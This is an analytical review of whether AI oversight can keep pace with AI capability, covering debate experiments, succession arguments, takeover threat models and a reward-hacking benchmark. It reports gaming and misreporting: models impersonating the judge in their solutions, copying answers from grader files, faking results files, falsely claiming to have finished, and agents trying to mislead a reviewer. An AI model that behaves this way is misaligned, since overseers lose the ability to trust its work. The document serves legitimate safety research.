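Suppose an overseer and the system it checks start with equal general ability and equal skill at the oversight task, so the overseer wins 50% of the time. Both then gain 1,000 points of general ability. For each of those points, the overseer gains 0.8 points of oversight skill, while the system gains 1 point of skill at evading oversight.

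The overseer's skill rises by 800 points and the system's by 1,000. The gap between them is now 200 points, and the overseer's win rate falls to

1 / (1 + 10^(200/400)) ≈ 24%

The two sides would still be equal in general ability. If each gained another 1,000 general points, the gap would be 400 points and the overseer's win rate would be 9%. To keep its win rate at 50% while the system gained its first 1,000 points, the overseer would need to gain 1,250.

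These slopes are invented, and reversing them would instead raise the overseer's win rate to 76%. But they show that a small difference in slope can have a large effect on the win rate, even though an overseer that improves 80% as efficiently as its opponent sounds nearly good enough.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

The main reply is that an overseer doesn't need to match the system, because judging work is usually easier than producing it. Leike called this "a really general principle". A spectator can see who won a tennis match without being able to play, and a customer can choose a good phone without being able to build one. Computer science has a formal version in the class NP, which consists of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, though most computer scientists believe that some are very slow to solve.

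Leike acknowledged exceptions. Encrypting a message is easy but breaking the encryption is very hard, and signing one's name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Deliberately hidden flaws resemble both cases, because the person who hid the flaw knows where it is. Leike still thought the principle held for alignment research, since otherwise even people with good ideas would struggle to convince anyone else.

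If judging is easier, overseers start with an advantage, but they may still improve more slowly. If the overseer in the previous example starts with 200 extra points, it wins 76% of the time instead of 50%. With the same slopes, its win rate falls to 50% after a gain of 1,000 general points and to 24% after 2,000. An advantage at one level of capability therefore doesn't show that the advantage will last. The argument that judging is easier still works if the tasks stay within a limited range, or if the advantage of judging grows with difficulty.

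Debate is meant to make the advantage last. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. The judge doesn't have to work through the whole problem if a debater can point to the single step that is wrong. Decomposition similarly splits a hard judgement into smaller ones that a weak judge can make. Later theoretical work by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues describes debates in which a dishonest side gains nothing from having exponentially more computing power. If real debates worked that way, the capability gap would not matter, even if it grew. However, a dishonest debater may make an argument so tangled that nobody can find the faulty step.

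*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the head start and debate together, using five pairs of stronger and weaker models. The stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, then the same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed. The weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the proposer also defended its answer to the judge without a critic.

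In every pair, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, but the critic helped the judge in only three pairs. In those, it raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points. The score is an average of how well the judge identified right answers and wrong ones. In one of the three pairs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the logic puzzles alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5%. The judge's score still rose by 14 points, which is good evidence that a judge can be useful on problems it can't solve.

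In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it could add little. The judges also did less checking when a critic was present. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one, because it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

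The three pairs that benefited were also the most capable, which gives some hope that debate will work better as models improve. But five pairs are too few to establish this, and the team cautioned that its explanation was a hypothesis. The team also used the verdicts only to evaluate finished answers, not for training, so the stronger model could not learn the judge's weaknesses.

### Training a stronger model with a weaker judge

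*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most informative recent test of a weak judge overseeing a strong model, because it measured what happened as training continued.

The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they kept unchanged and that could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the gap between them widened.

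The team compared three sources of reward:

- In the baseline, the judge read the model's solution and voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The model's reward was the share of votes in its favour.
- In debate, a critic first tried to show that the answer was wrong, and the judge then read both sides. The same model played both roles. If the solver's reward was *r*, the critic's was 1 − *r*.
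- In the third version, a program compared the answer with the known solution. This showed roughly how well training could go with a perfect judge.

In the baseline, the judge accepted more and more answers while the model's accuracy fell after an early peak. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

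With debate, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak instead of declining. Peak accuracy on the test problems was 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with known solutions, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. That gain is small, but holding the peak may matter more, since developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

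The team then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The baseline model learned to exploit this judge even sooner. When the solver could answer the critic, accuracy rose almost to the level the normal judge had reached with ordinary debate. Within this range, more debate partly made up for a less able judge.

Debate worked only after some careful balancing. In early trials without a word limit, the critic almost always won by writing at great length, which persuaded the judge. The team solved this with limits of up to 150 words, but thought that exploiting the judge was probably the default outcome without such restrictions. The limits also leave less room to explain a subtle error. With the weakened judge, critics in ordinary debate often bluffed, and some invented quotations from the solution. A separate test rewarded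 the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side was right, but the critic learned to do this only slowly.

The experiment supports the claim that a better method can compensate for a widening gap, but the gap was never large. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems, and the model it judged peaked at about 75%. The two models had similar designs and training data, and every problem had a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent study in which Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that study, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

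### Whether the gap is what matters

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy" (the policy is the model in training). Wang (2026) asked in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* whether the gap between judge and policy determines how fast and how far a model learns to fool its judge, or whether the judge's quality matters more.

Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, the judges' approval rose wherever Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on unseen problems never improved by more than 4 percentage points. One 3-billion-parameter judge's approval of the smaller model's answers rose from 57% to 91%, while the accuracy of those answers fell from 33% to 25%. The judge was at least as large as the model in all but one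 combination, so a judge can be larger than the model it checks and still be easy to fool.

One comparison contradicted the gap explanation. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a bigger lead over the smaller model, in both size and measured skill, than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one. If the gap determined how quickly a model fooled its judge, the smaller model should have taken at least as long as the larger one. Instead, it took about 26 training steps, compared with 90 for the larger model.

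Models tended to fool a judge less thoroughly when the judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the gap was weaker, at −0.30, and its margin of error included zero. Wang cautioned that 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations formally. The only judge smaller than its model solved problems about as well as the model did, so the study provides little evidence about judges that are far behind.

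If the judge's own quality matters more than the gap between the judge and the system it checks, a constant gap would not be enough to protect a poor judge from exploitation. A widening gap would also be less alarming, provided the judge kept improving at catching the particular errors it faced.

### People as judges

Some evidence suggests that debate helps human overseers more than it helps small language models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected judgements from 507 people on scientific and technological topics that most of them knew little about. In the main experiment, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

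An accuracy of 57.6% is still low when guessing would give 50%. Combining the weighted votes of several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges that were not assigned prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall was not statistically significant.

Skilled debaters can also exploit people's weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to name the culprit in detective stories after reading an AI debate. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Across all the tricks, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers used only manipulated debates that had changed at least one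 AI judge's verdict, so an average manipulated debate might have a smaller effect. They did not test whether more capable debaters would shift verdicts further. If they would, scale would give the side being judged an advantage unrelated to the quality of its work.

Most of this evidence comes from experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using these scalable oversight protocols in production.

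## The premise that AI labour can supply the missing oversight

The number of human reviewers cannot grow as fast as the number of AI systems, so most overseers of much stronger systems would have to be AI systems themselves. A developer who runs twice as many AI workers can also run twice as many AI checkers. This idea is usually implicit in the succession argument, but Clymer states it explicitly in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025).

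Clymer's essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As Clymer reads them, they argue that developers train AI on tasks that are easy to grade, in situations where it can't cause a disaster, so nobody can predict what it will do once it is far more intelligent and has far more options. Clymer accepts that an AI's behaviour after such a leap would be hard to predict, but he thinks developers can replace the leap with many small steps.

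### Clymer's argument

1. Developers can train AI agents to follow instructions reliably on research tasks that would take a human expert about 12 months, because people can still check whether the agents obeyed.
2. Building a trustworthy agent for 24-month tasks is itself something a 12-month agent can do.
3. The same is true at each later step, so every generation has to align only a slightly more capable successor.
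4. The labour that goes into oversight "scales commensurably with AI capability", so the job does not obviously become much harder from one generation to the next.
5. Therefore a chain of such steps could plausibly end in trustworthy systems far more capable than people.

The second premise looks odd, since a 12-month agent can't do the work it has to judge. Clymer suggests two solutions. Many 12-month agents could work together to score one 24-month agent. They could also collect hard forecasting questions from historical data and hide the outcomes from the agent being trained. Because the 12-month agents would know the outcomes, they could score forecasts they couldn't have made themselves.

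The chain can also start from an agent that is only partly trustworthy. Clymer describes a "god emperor test", which an AI passes if it would leave democratic institutions in charge even if it could hold unlimited power. He thinks most people would fail. His early agents don't have to pass, because they need only follow instructions on research tasks similar to those in their training. To seize power, they would have to disobey on one of those tasks. He grants that they might, since they might already be scheming by the time they can do hard research.

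Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their book that an AI able to solve alignment would have to exceed humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI before solving alignment. Clymer thinks agents capable of a year's research would be enough, perhaps with thousands working together. He argues that ten thousand copies of the best researchers, running at ten times human speed, could do more in a few months than the field has done so far. Some research has to happen in sequence, and extra copies can't speed that up, but he suggests a short pause in development could provide the necessary time.

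Clymer thinks the arguments are compatible with a probability of AI takeover anywhere between 10% and 90%, so an objection can weaken his reasoning without showing that takeover is nearly certain, which is the view he disputes.

The fourth premise is about labour, which is an input to oversight. Overseers must be able to tell good work from bad, and more labour increases that ability only under certain conditions.

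### Losses along the chain

A commenter on the essay asked how people would oversee an AI doing alignment research. Clymer replied by asking how people would oversee superintelligences building vast structures around the sun. His answer was that slightly weaker superintelligences would oversee that work, and still weaker ones would have overseen those, so people have to align only the first system in the chain. This explains why human ability need not limit the later steps, but it assumes that each system passes its trustworthiness on to the next.

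The commenter replied that some trust might be lost at each step. If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each generation, it has about an 82% chance of surviving 10 generations and about a 36% chance of surviving 50. A 90% chance of surviving 50 generations would require a success rate of about 99.8% per generation.

The 98% was an example, and a constant rate across steps is an assumption. Clymer expects that "instruction following begets better instruction following", which would make later steps safer. If the chance of failure starts at 2% and halves with each step, the chain has about a 96% chance of never failing, however long it runs.

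The calculation also treats every failure as permanent. If developers could repair a broken link with a 20% chance per generation, about 91% of generations would be trustworthy in the long run, even with a constant 2% failure rate. But somebody would have to notice the broken link first, and a misaligned generation might help to hide it. Taking fewer, larger steps would not necessarily help, since Engels and colleagues found that larger steps are harder.

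The commenter also doubted whether success at one step prepares a system for the next. If alignment had a simple core, an AI that had learned it once could pass it on. But people who hope to reach alignment through gradual oversight tend to picture something messier, more like experience with ten thousand special cases. An overseer that no longer makes up facts is a better overseer in general, but it may be hardly any better at stopping its successor from flattering users.

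### Alignment is harder to verify than capability

The AI researcher Leo Gao has described how such a chain could break even if it began well. He assumed for the sake of argument that current systems are mostly aligned and nearly match the best human researchers, although he doubts that they are that capable. He thought the first link would then be fairly easy. But he argued that at some later link, a model will be able to build its successor and unable to align it.

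His reason is that progress on capability is easier to check than progress on alignment. Anyone can test a supposed superintelligence by asking it to earn a trillion dollars, and even cheating on that scale would take enormous ability. To verify that it is aligned, people must be able to tell when it is deceiving them, which gets harder as the system gets smarter.

Gao himself raised several replies. Capability isn't perfectly measurable either, since developers often tune models to do well on benchmarks and nobody then takes the scores at face value. The contrast is clearest for extreme abilities and weaker for the next small improvement, which is what Clymer's chain requires.

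Developers could also give alignment a larger share of their resources. Gao thought this would fail if nobody could recognise good alignment research, because extra effort would produce more work of unknown quality. It might succeed if researchers found a property that is stricter than alignment but easier to check, because they could then spend the extra resources on meeting it.

Clymer's hidden answers help with only part of this problem. A weak overseer can grade a stronger forecaster against the recorded outcomes of elections and experiments, but historical data don't show whether a new kind of AI will stay obedient when it has the chance to disobey. An agent trained to predict past outcomes might become excellent at forecasting without becoming more trustworthy.

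### The comparison with computer security

The commenter who raised the 98% figure also compared Clymer's plan with computer security. Programmers who fix security holes get better at it, and they now have far more tools and colleagues. Yet the number of holes doesn't fall steadily to zero, because other programmers keep adding features that attackers can try to exploit. If AI systems work the same way, the labour available for oversight may grow only as fast as the need for it.

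One reply is that software doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. People bank online although banks have security flaws, because defenders usually find the serious ones in time or limit the damage. The comparison with software therefore doesn't settle how much coverage is enough, or whether defenders do better or worse as systems grow.

EleutherAI's model of AI governability puts numbers on this contest. It has a stock of monitoring and repair tools, *M*, such as audits, filters and corrected training data. Against this stands a stock of ways for misbehaviour to escape, *E*. The share of misbehaviour that the tools cover is

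*M* / (*M* + *E*)

With 60 units of *M* and 40 of *E*, the tools cover 60%. If both grow tenfold, developers have ten times as many tools, but coverage is still 60%. In the formula for uncaught harm, the share missed would stay at 40% while the number of actions rose.

Uncooperative AI systems add to *E* by finding ways to evade monitors. *E* also grows without evasion, because expanding automation creates new places for things to go wrong. If no AI system tried to evade the monitors and a fixed share of AI labour went into building them, coverage would settle at a level below 100%, determined by how fast monitoring grows relative to *E*.

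In EleutherAI's central estimate, uncooperative work starts at 5% of the AI labour that builds new AI and settles at about 25%, which is above the 10% level that EleutherAI treats as the start of high risk. The share would end just below 10% if cooperative systems accidentally produced uncooperative ones half as often as assumed, or if detection and repair were three to six times more effective. Slightly more pessimistic assumptions lead to a complete takeover.

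These figures show how sensitive the result is, but they are a poor basis for a forecast. EleutherAI says that several important inputs rest on weak evidence. It also counts all observed misbehaviour as the kind that reproduces itself in later systems, though it says this is not true today. The model itself assumes proportionality, since each unit of new automation adds a constant amount to *E*. EleutherAI acknowledges that the true amount could rise or fall as technology improves.

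### Convincing safety assessments that are wrong

The worries so far mostly involve AI systems that deceive or evade their overseers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the chain could fail even if no agent in it were scheming. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, and its last author, Geoffrey Irving, co-invented AI debate.

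Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of agents helps people study the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming. If developers know they have found no way to align the new agent, they can at least stop. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned that the assessment will look convincing but be wrong.

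They expect this because much alignment research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways. Developers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what happens, so they study substitutes such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Someone must then judge how much the results reveal about the powerful system. An agent that learns from flawed human judgements of this kind will learn the flaws too.

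Combining the results is also difficult. Suppose the initial chance that a new agent is scheming is 50%, and each of ten papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, even if every paper reported its experiment correctly. More AI labour could produce a thousand papers instead of ten without reducing this risk, because copies of one model share weights and training data and may share blind spots.

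The paper accepts that human researchers make both kinds of mistake, but gives several reasons why mistakes may be harder to find in research done by AI. Training on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. Agents can also make errors that no person would think to look for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under test that it is being tested. Reviewers with far more papers to read may also check each one less carefully.

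The paper supports this concern with examples from current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But people caught these failures, and the tasks were extreme cases. The examples show that agents produce misleading work under pressure, but not how often that work would pass review.

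Repeated testing often corrects bad scientific judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, but later experiments and theories led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but they argue that one overconfident assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake. Their argument is strongest for systems that could do irreversible damage. Developers can still learn from the failures of weaker systems, as Garriga-Alonso argued.

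The paper also describes two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that are easier to check and rely on the skill carrying over, but they would need another way to find out whether it had. They could also use scalable oversight to divide a hard judgement into easier ones. That would help if people judged the parts more reliably than the whole, but existing methods such as debate have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues present these difficulties as open research problems.

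### A proportional budget with a shrinking result

Even honest and competent AI labour might not keep oversight in step with capability. Let *A* be capability and *S* the ability to oversee, and suppose capability grows exponentially:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*

Developers devote a fixed share *θ* of their AI labour to oversight research. The amount of labour is proportional to *A*, so the oversight budget grows exactly as fast as capability. But suppose that each advance in oversight makes the next one harder to find:

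d*S*/d*t* = *θA*/*S*

Multiplying both sides by 2*S* gives d(*S*²)/d*t* = 2*θA*. Because *A* is its own rate of growth, this integrates to

*S*² = *S*₀² + 2*θ*(*A* − *A*₀)

where *S*₀ and *A*₀ are the starting values. Once *A* is large, *S* is approximately √(2*θA*), and the ratio *S*/*A* is approximately √(2*θ*/*A*), which tends to zero. If both quantities start at 1, the results are:

| Capability | Oversight with a 10% share | Oversight with a 40% share |
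|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 44.7 | 89.4 |

With a 10% share, oversight becomes about 45 times better, while capability and the oversight budget both grow 10,000 times. Quadrupling the share only doubles the improvement in oversight.

The conclusion depends on the division by *S*. If advances in oversight never became harder, the second equation would be d*S*/d*t* = *θA*, and *S*/*A* would settle at *θ*. Clymer's premise about labour would then be enough to keep ability proportional too. His argument therefore also needs a premise about how quickly oversight research gets harder compared with capability research.

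Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, analyse a more general race. The paper is mainly about the timing of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. In one section, a constant share *θ* of AI labour goes to oversight and the rest to capability:

- d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1−*β*) × ((1 − *θ*)*kA*)^*λ*
- d*S*/d*t* = *c*ₛ × *S*^(1−*β*ₛ) × (*θkA*)^(*λ*ₛ)

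Here *λ* measures how much extra labour helps, *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and *c* and *k* are constants. The subscript *s* refers to oversight. The simple equation for *S* above is the case where *λ*ₛ = 1 and *β*ₛ = 2.

When *λ* is greater than *β*, capability in this model becomes infinite at a finite date, which is best read as the point where the model stops being realistic. As that date approaches, *S*/*A* tends to zero if *λ*ₛ − *β*ₛ is less than *λ* − *β*, and to infinity if it is greater. The share *θ* affects the limit only when the two differences are equal.

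For capability, the paper borrows illustrative values of 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, a difference of 0.39. If extra labour helps oversight research just as much, a *β*ₛ of 1.2 gives a difference of 0.2, and oversight eventually falls behind capability, whatever fixed share it receives. A *β*ₛ of 0.9 gives a difference of 0.5, and oversight pulls ahead. Nobody has measured these values for oversight, and the paper recommends measuring them.

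Raising the share over time doesn't guarantee success either. In one of the paper's examples, the share of labour diverted to oversight rises towards 100%. This prevents the explosion and leaves capability growing exponentially, but *S*/*A* still tends to zero.

Li and colleagues warn that using *S*/*A* to measure whether oversight is adequate is "a modelling assumption, not a theorem about alignment". If judging work stays much easier than producing it, a falling ratio could be harmless. They also stress that their result doesn't make fixed safety spending useless, because a larger share can improve oversight over any finite period and leave more time to intervene, which may matter more than what happens in the limit.

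### Automated research on known failures

Recent experiments give Clymer's side some support. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open oversight problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They report that the agents outperformed human researchers.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers a wider range of problems. It includes ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, among them deception, flattery, reward hacking and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. The agents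 could see their scores but not the test questions, and they could not copy behaviour from a stronger model.

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is evidence that the methods carry over to larger models, though all of these models were much less capable than the leading systems.

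The team also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. They had up to eight hours to develop each proposal. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. This comparison favoured the agents, because they could revise their methods and the people could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it included some luck. Still, an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so developers could afford many more attempts by agents.

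In another test, closer to the situation in Clymer's argument, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The training data contained only about 2,400 examples.

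This supports the claim that a weaker model can do useful work on its successor's alignment. But the two models scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of capability, so the gap between them was very small. People had also chosen the failures, and Sonnet 5 could check its progress against a ready-made audit. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with cases where no such audit exists or nobody knows how far to trust it.

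Chen and colleagues confirmed that their agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. The team noted that its agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the monitoring might work less well against agents that were.

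Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on alignment is harder to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each experiment was short, but more serious failures may appear only after a model has worked for days. In the equations above, slower feedback would reduce what each unit of oversight labour achieves.

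### Code review at a company that doubled its output

A software company has already had to find extra oversight for a large increase in AI work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged.

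The company roughly reached its goal after ten months. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried a label attributing them to AI, and active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. Because there were also more developers, the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
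| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

AI labour did supply much of the missing review, measured by the number of changes reviewed. People also did more reviewing than before. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number that received a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. But the number that no person reviewed at all rose from about 11 to 99.

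The available measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that the automated reviewers were good enough, or that much of the earlier human review had added little.

He and colleagues interpret it only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Their measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain. The study covers only one company, which was unusually favourable to AI and set no limits on spending for the tools. It did not compare how many faults AI and human reviewers caught. The rise from 19% to 84% therefore measures how much review the company automated, and the share of faults that escaped review remains unknown.

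## The premise that tasks stay as difficult as they were

Even if overseers keep pace, harm can rise if systems misbehave more often. Most safety tests measure this rate of misbehaviour, *q* in the formula for uncaught harm. The trend argument relies on such tests, which give an old and a new model the same tasks, but in actual use people tend to give the stronger model harder ones.

A hospital's best surgeon may lose more patients than a junior colleague because she gets the most dangerous cases. Comparing the two on similar patients is the right way to choose a surgeon, but it poorly predicts how many of her patients will die next year. Similarly, a fixed safety test is a good way to compare AI models on the same tasks, but it poorly predicts how often a more capable model will fail if people give it harder tasks.

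Suppose a share *w*₁ of a system's tasks are easy and a share *w*₂ are hard, and the system misbehaves at rates *q*₁ and *q*₂ on them. Its overall rate is

*q* = *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂

A better model lowers *q*₁ and *q*₂, but the overall rate can still rise if enough of the work shifts to the hard tasks. Anyone who uses a fixed test to predict how a model will behave in deployment, without mentioning the share of hard tasks, has assumed that this share stays the same.

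### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has grown quickly. On METR's original set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

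*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements that November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

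These measurements cover what models can do, but there is less evidence about what people ask them to do. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most work and smaller models for simple, high-volume jobs such as sorting. He recommends the stronger Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, including the kind that "raises your ambitions". If other users follow similar advice, the strongest model will always get the hardest work.

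### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

To find out whether harder tasks lead to more misbehaviour, a researcher has to change the difficulty without adding shortcuts. Thaman (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* with 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

Each model worked in a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access, where it could run programs and read and write files. The tasks came from four families: processing data and training a small model on it, tracing a fault through server logs, making a program run faster, and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Each family had six steps, which a model could do separately or as part of a chain. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring.

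Thaman based the sandbox on public test environments, which often leave grading files where a model can read them. Solving one log task honestly took about eight tool calls (single commands or uses of a program), but OpenAI's o3 found an index meant for the grader and copied the answers from it in two. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero found that the checker only required a results file and a model file, so it invented the results and submitted an empty model file.

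Fixed rules flagged this kind of behaviour from a log of every command a model ran and every file it opened. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed cases. The benchmark scores correctness separately, so a model can get the right answer and still count as having exploited the task.

Every step also had a hard version with two to ten times as much data and complications such as misleading files, tighter time limits and extra hidden checks. The available shortcuts were the same in both versions. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones.

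| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models, including the six not shown here. If rises and falls had been equally likely, the chance of this would have been 1 in 8,192. The average across the models doubled, from 4.6% to 9.2%.

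A developer who tested Opus 4.5 only on the standard tasks would have seen no reward hacking. The evidence for the pattern across all 13 models is strong, but the evidence about any single model is weak, because each test costs between $5 and $50 and Thaman could afford only 10 instances per task family for each model. The rises from zero are not statistically significant on their own. With so few tests, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%, slightly more than Opus 4.5 scored on the hard tasks.

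According to Thaman, models exploit a task when the shortcut becomes much simpler than the honest solution. But harder tasks also take more steps, and each step is another chance to take a shortcut. The average exploit rate divided by the median number of tool calls is almost the same on standard tasks (about 0.38% per call) and hard ones (about 0.40%). This calculation is rough because runs with shortcuts often use fewer calls. Models also differed: on hard tasks, the rate per call roughly tripled for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and fell slightly for o3.

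If the rate per step stays constant, developers could predict behaviour on longer tasks by counting the steps. The extra harm would come from an increase in *n*, the number of actions, rather than in *q*. But a rate per task measured on short tasks would still be too low for long ones.

The benchmark also gives some support to optimists. Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, 88.5% and 87.9%, yet o3 exploited far more of them. Opus 4.5 had a lower exploit rate on hard tasks than o3 had on standard ones. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same design and pretraining, but V3 exploited 0.6% of standard tasks and R1-Zero 13.9%. After pretraining, V3 learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Their post-training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.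 Still, the way developers train a model can evidently have a larger effect on its exploit rate than doubling the work needed to solve a task.

### Chains of tasks

Thaman also had models complete chains of tasks, where each task depended on the results of the one before. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off.

Thaman attributes the jump to the order of the steps. In all four families, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against something the model can't see, such as hidden test data. A model can check its own work on the first four steps. A company might see a similar jump if it moved from asking an assistant for calculations, which the assistant can check itself, to asking for a sales forecast.

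The hidden checks always begin at the fifth step, so the experiment can't separate their effect from the effect of chain length. The sample is also small. Each of the 13 models completed five chains of each length, or 65 per length, so the average exploit rate of 8.1% at length five amounts to about five chains.

### Making shortcuts harder to take

In a further experiment, Thaman hardened the sandbox in four ways: removing grading files, varying file names or codes between runs, moving the grader out of reach, and checking that models had done each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

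Each of these measures alone left a rate of 3.8% to 5.2%. If their effects had been independent, all four together would have left about 1.3%. They actually left 0.8%, which suggests that some of the measures blocked shortcuts that models would otherwise have used to get around the others.

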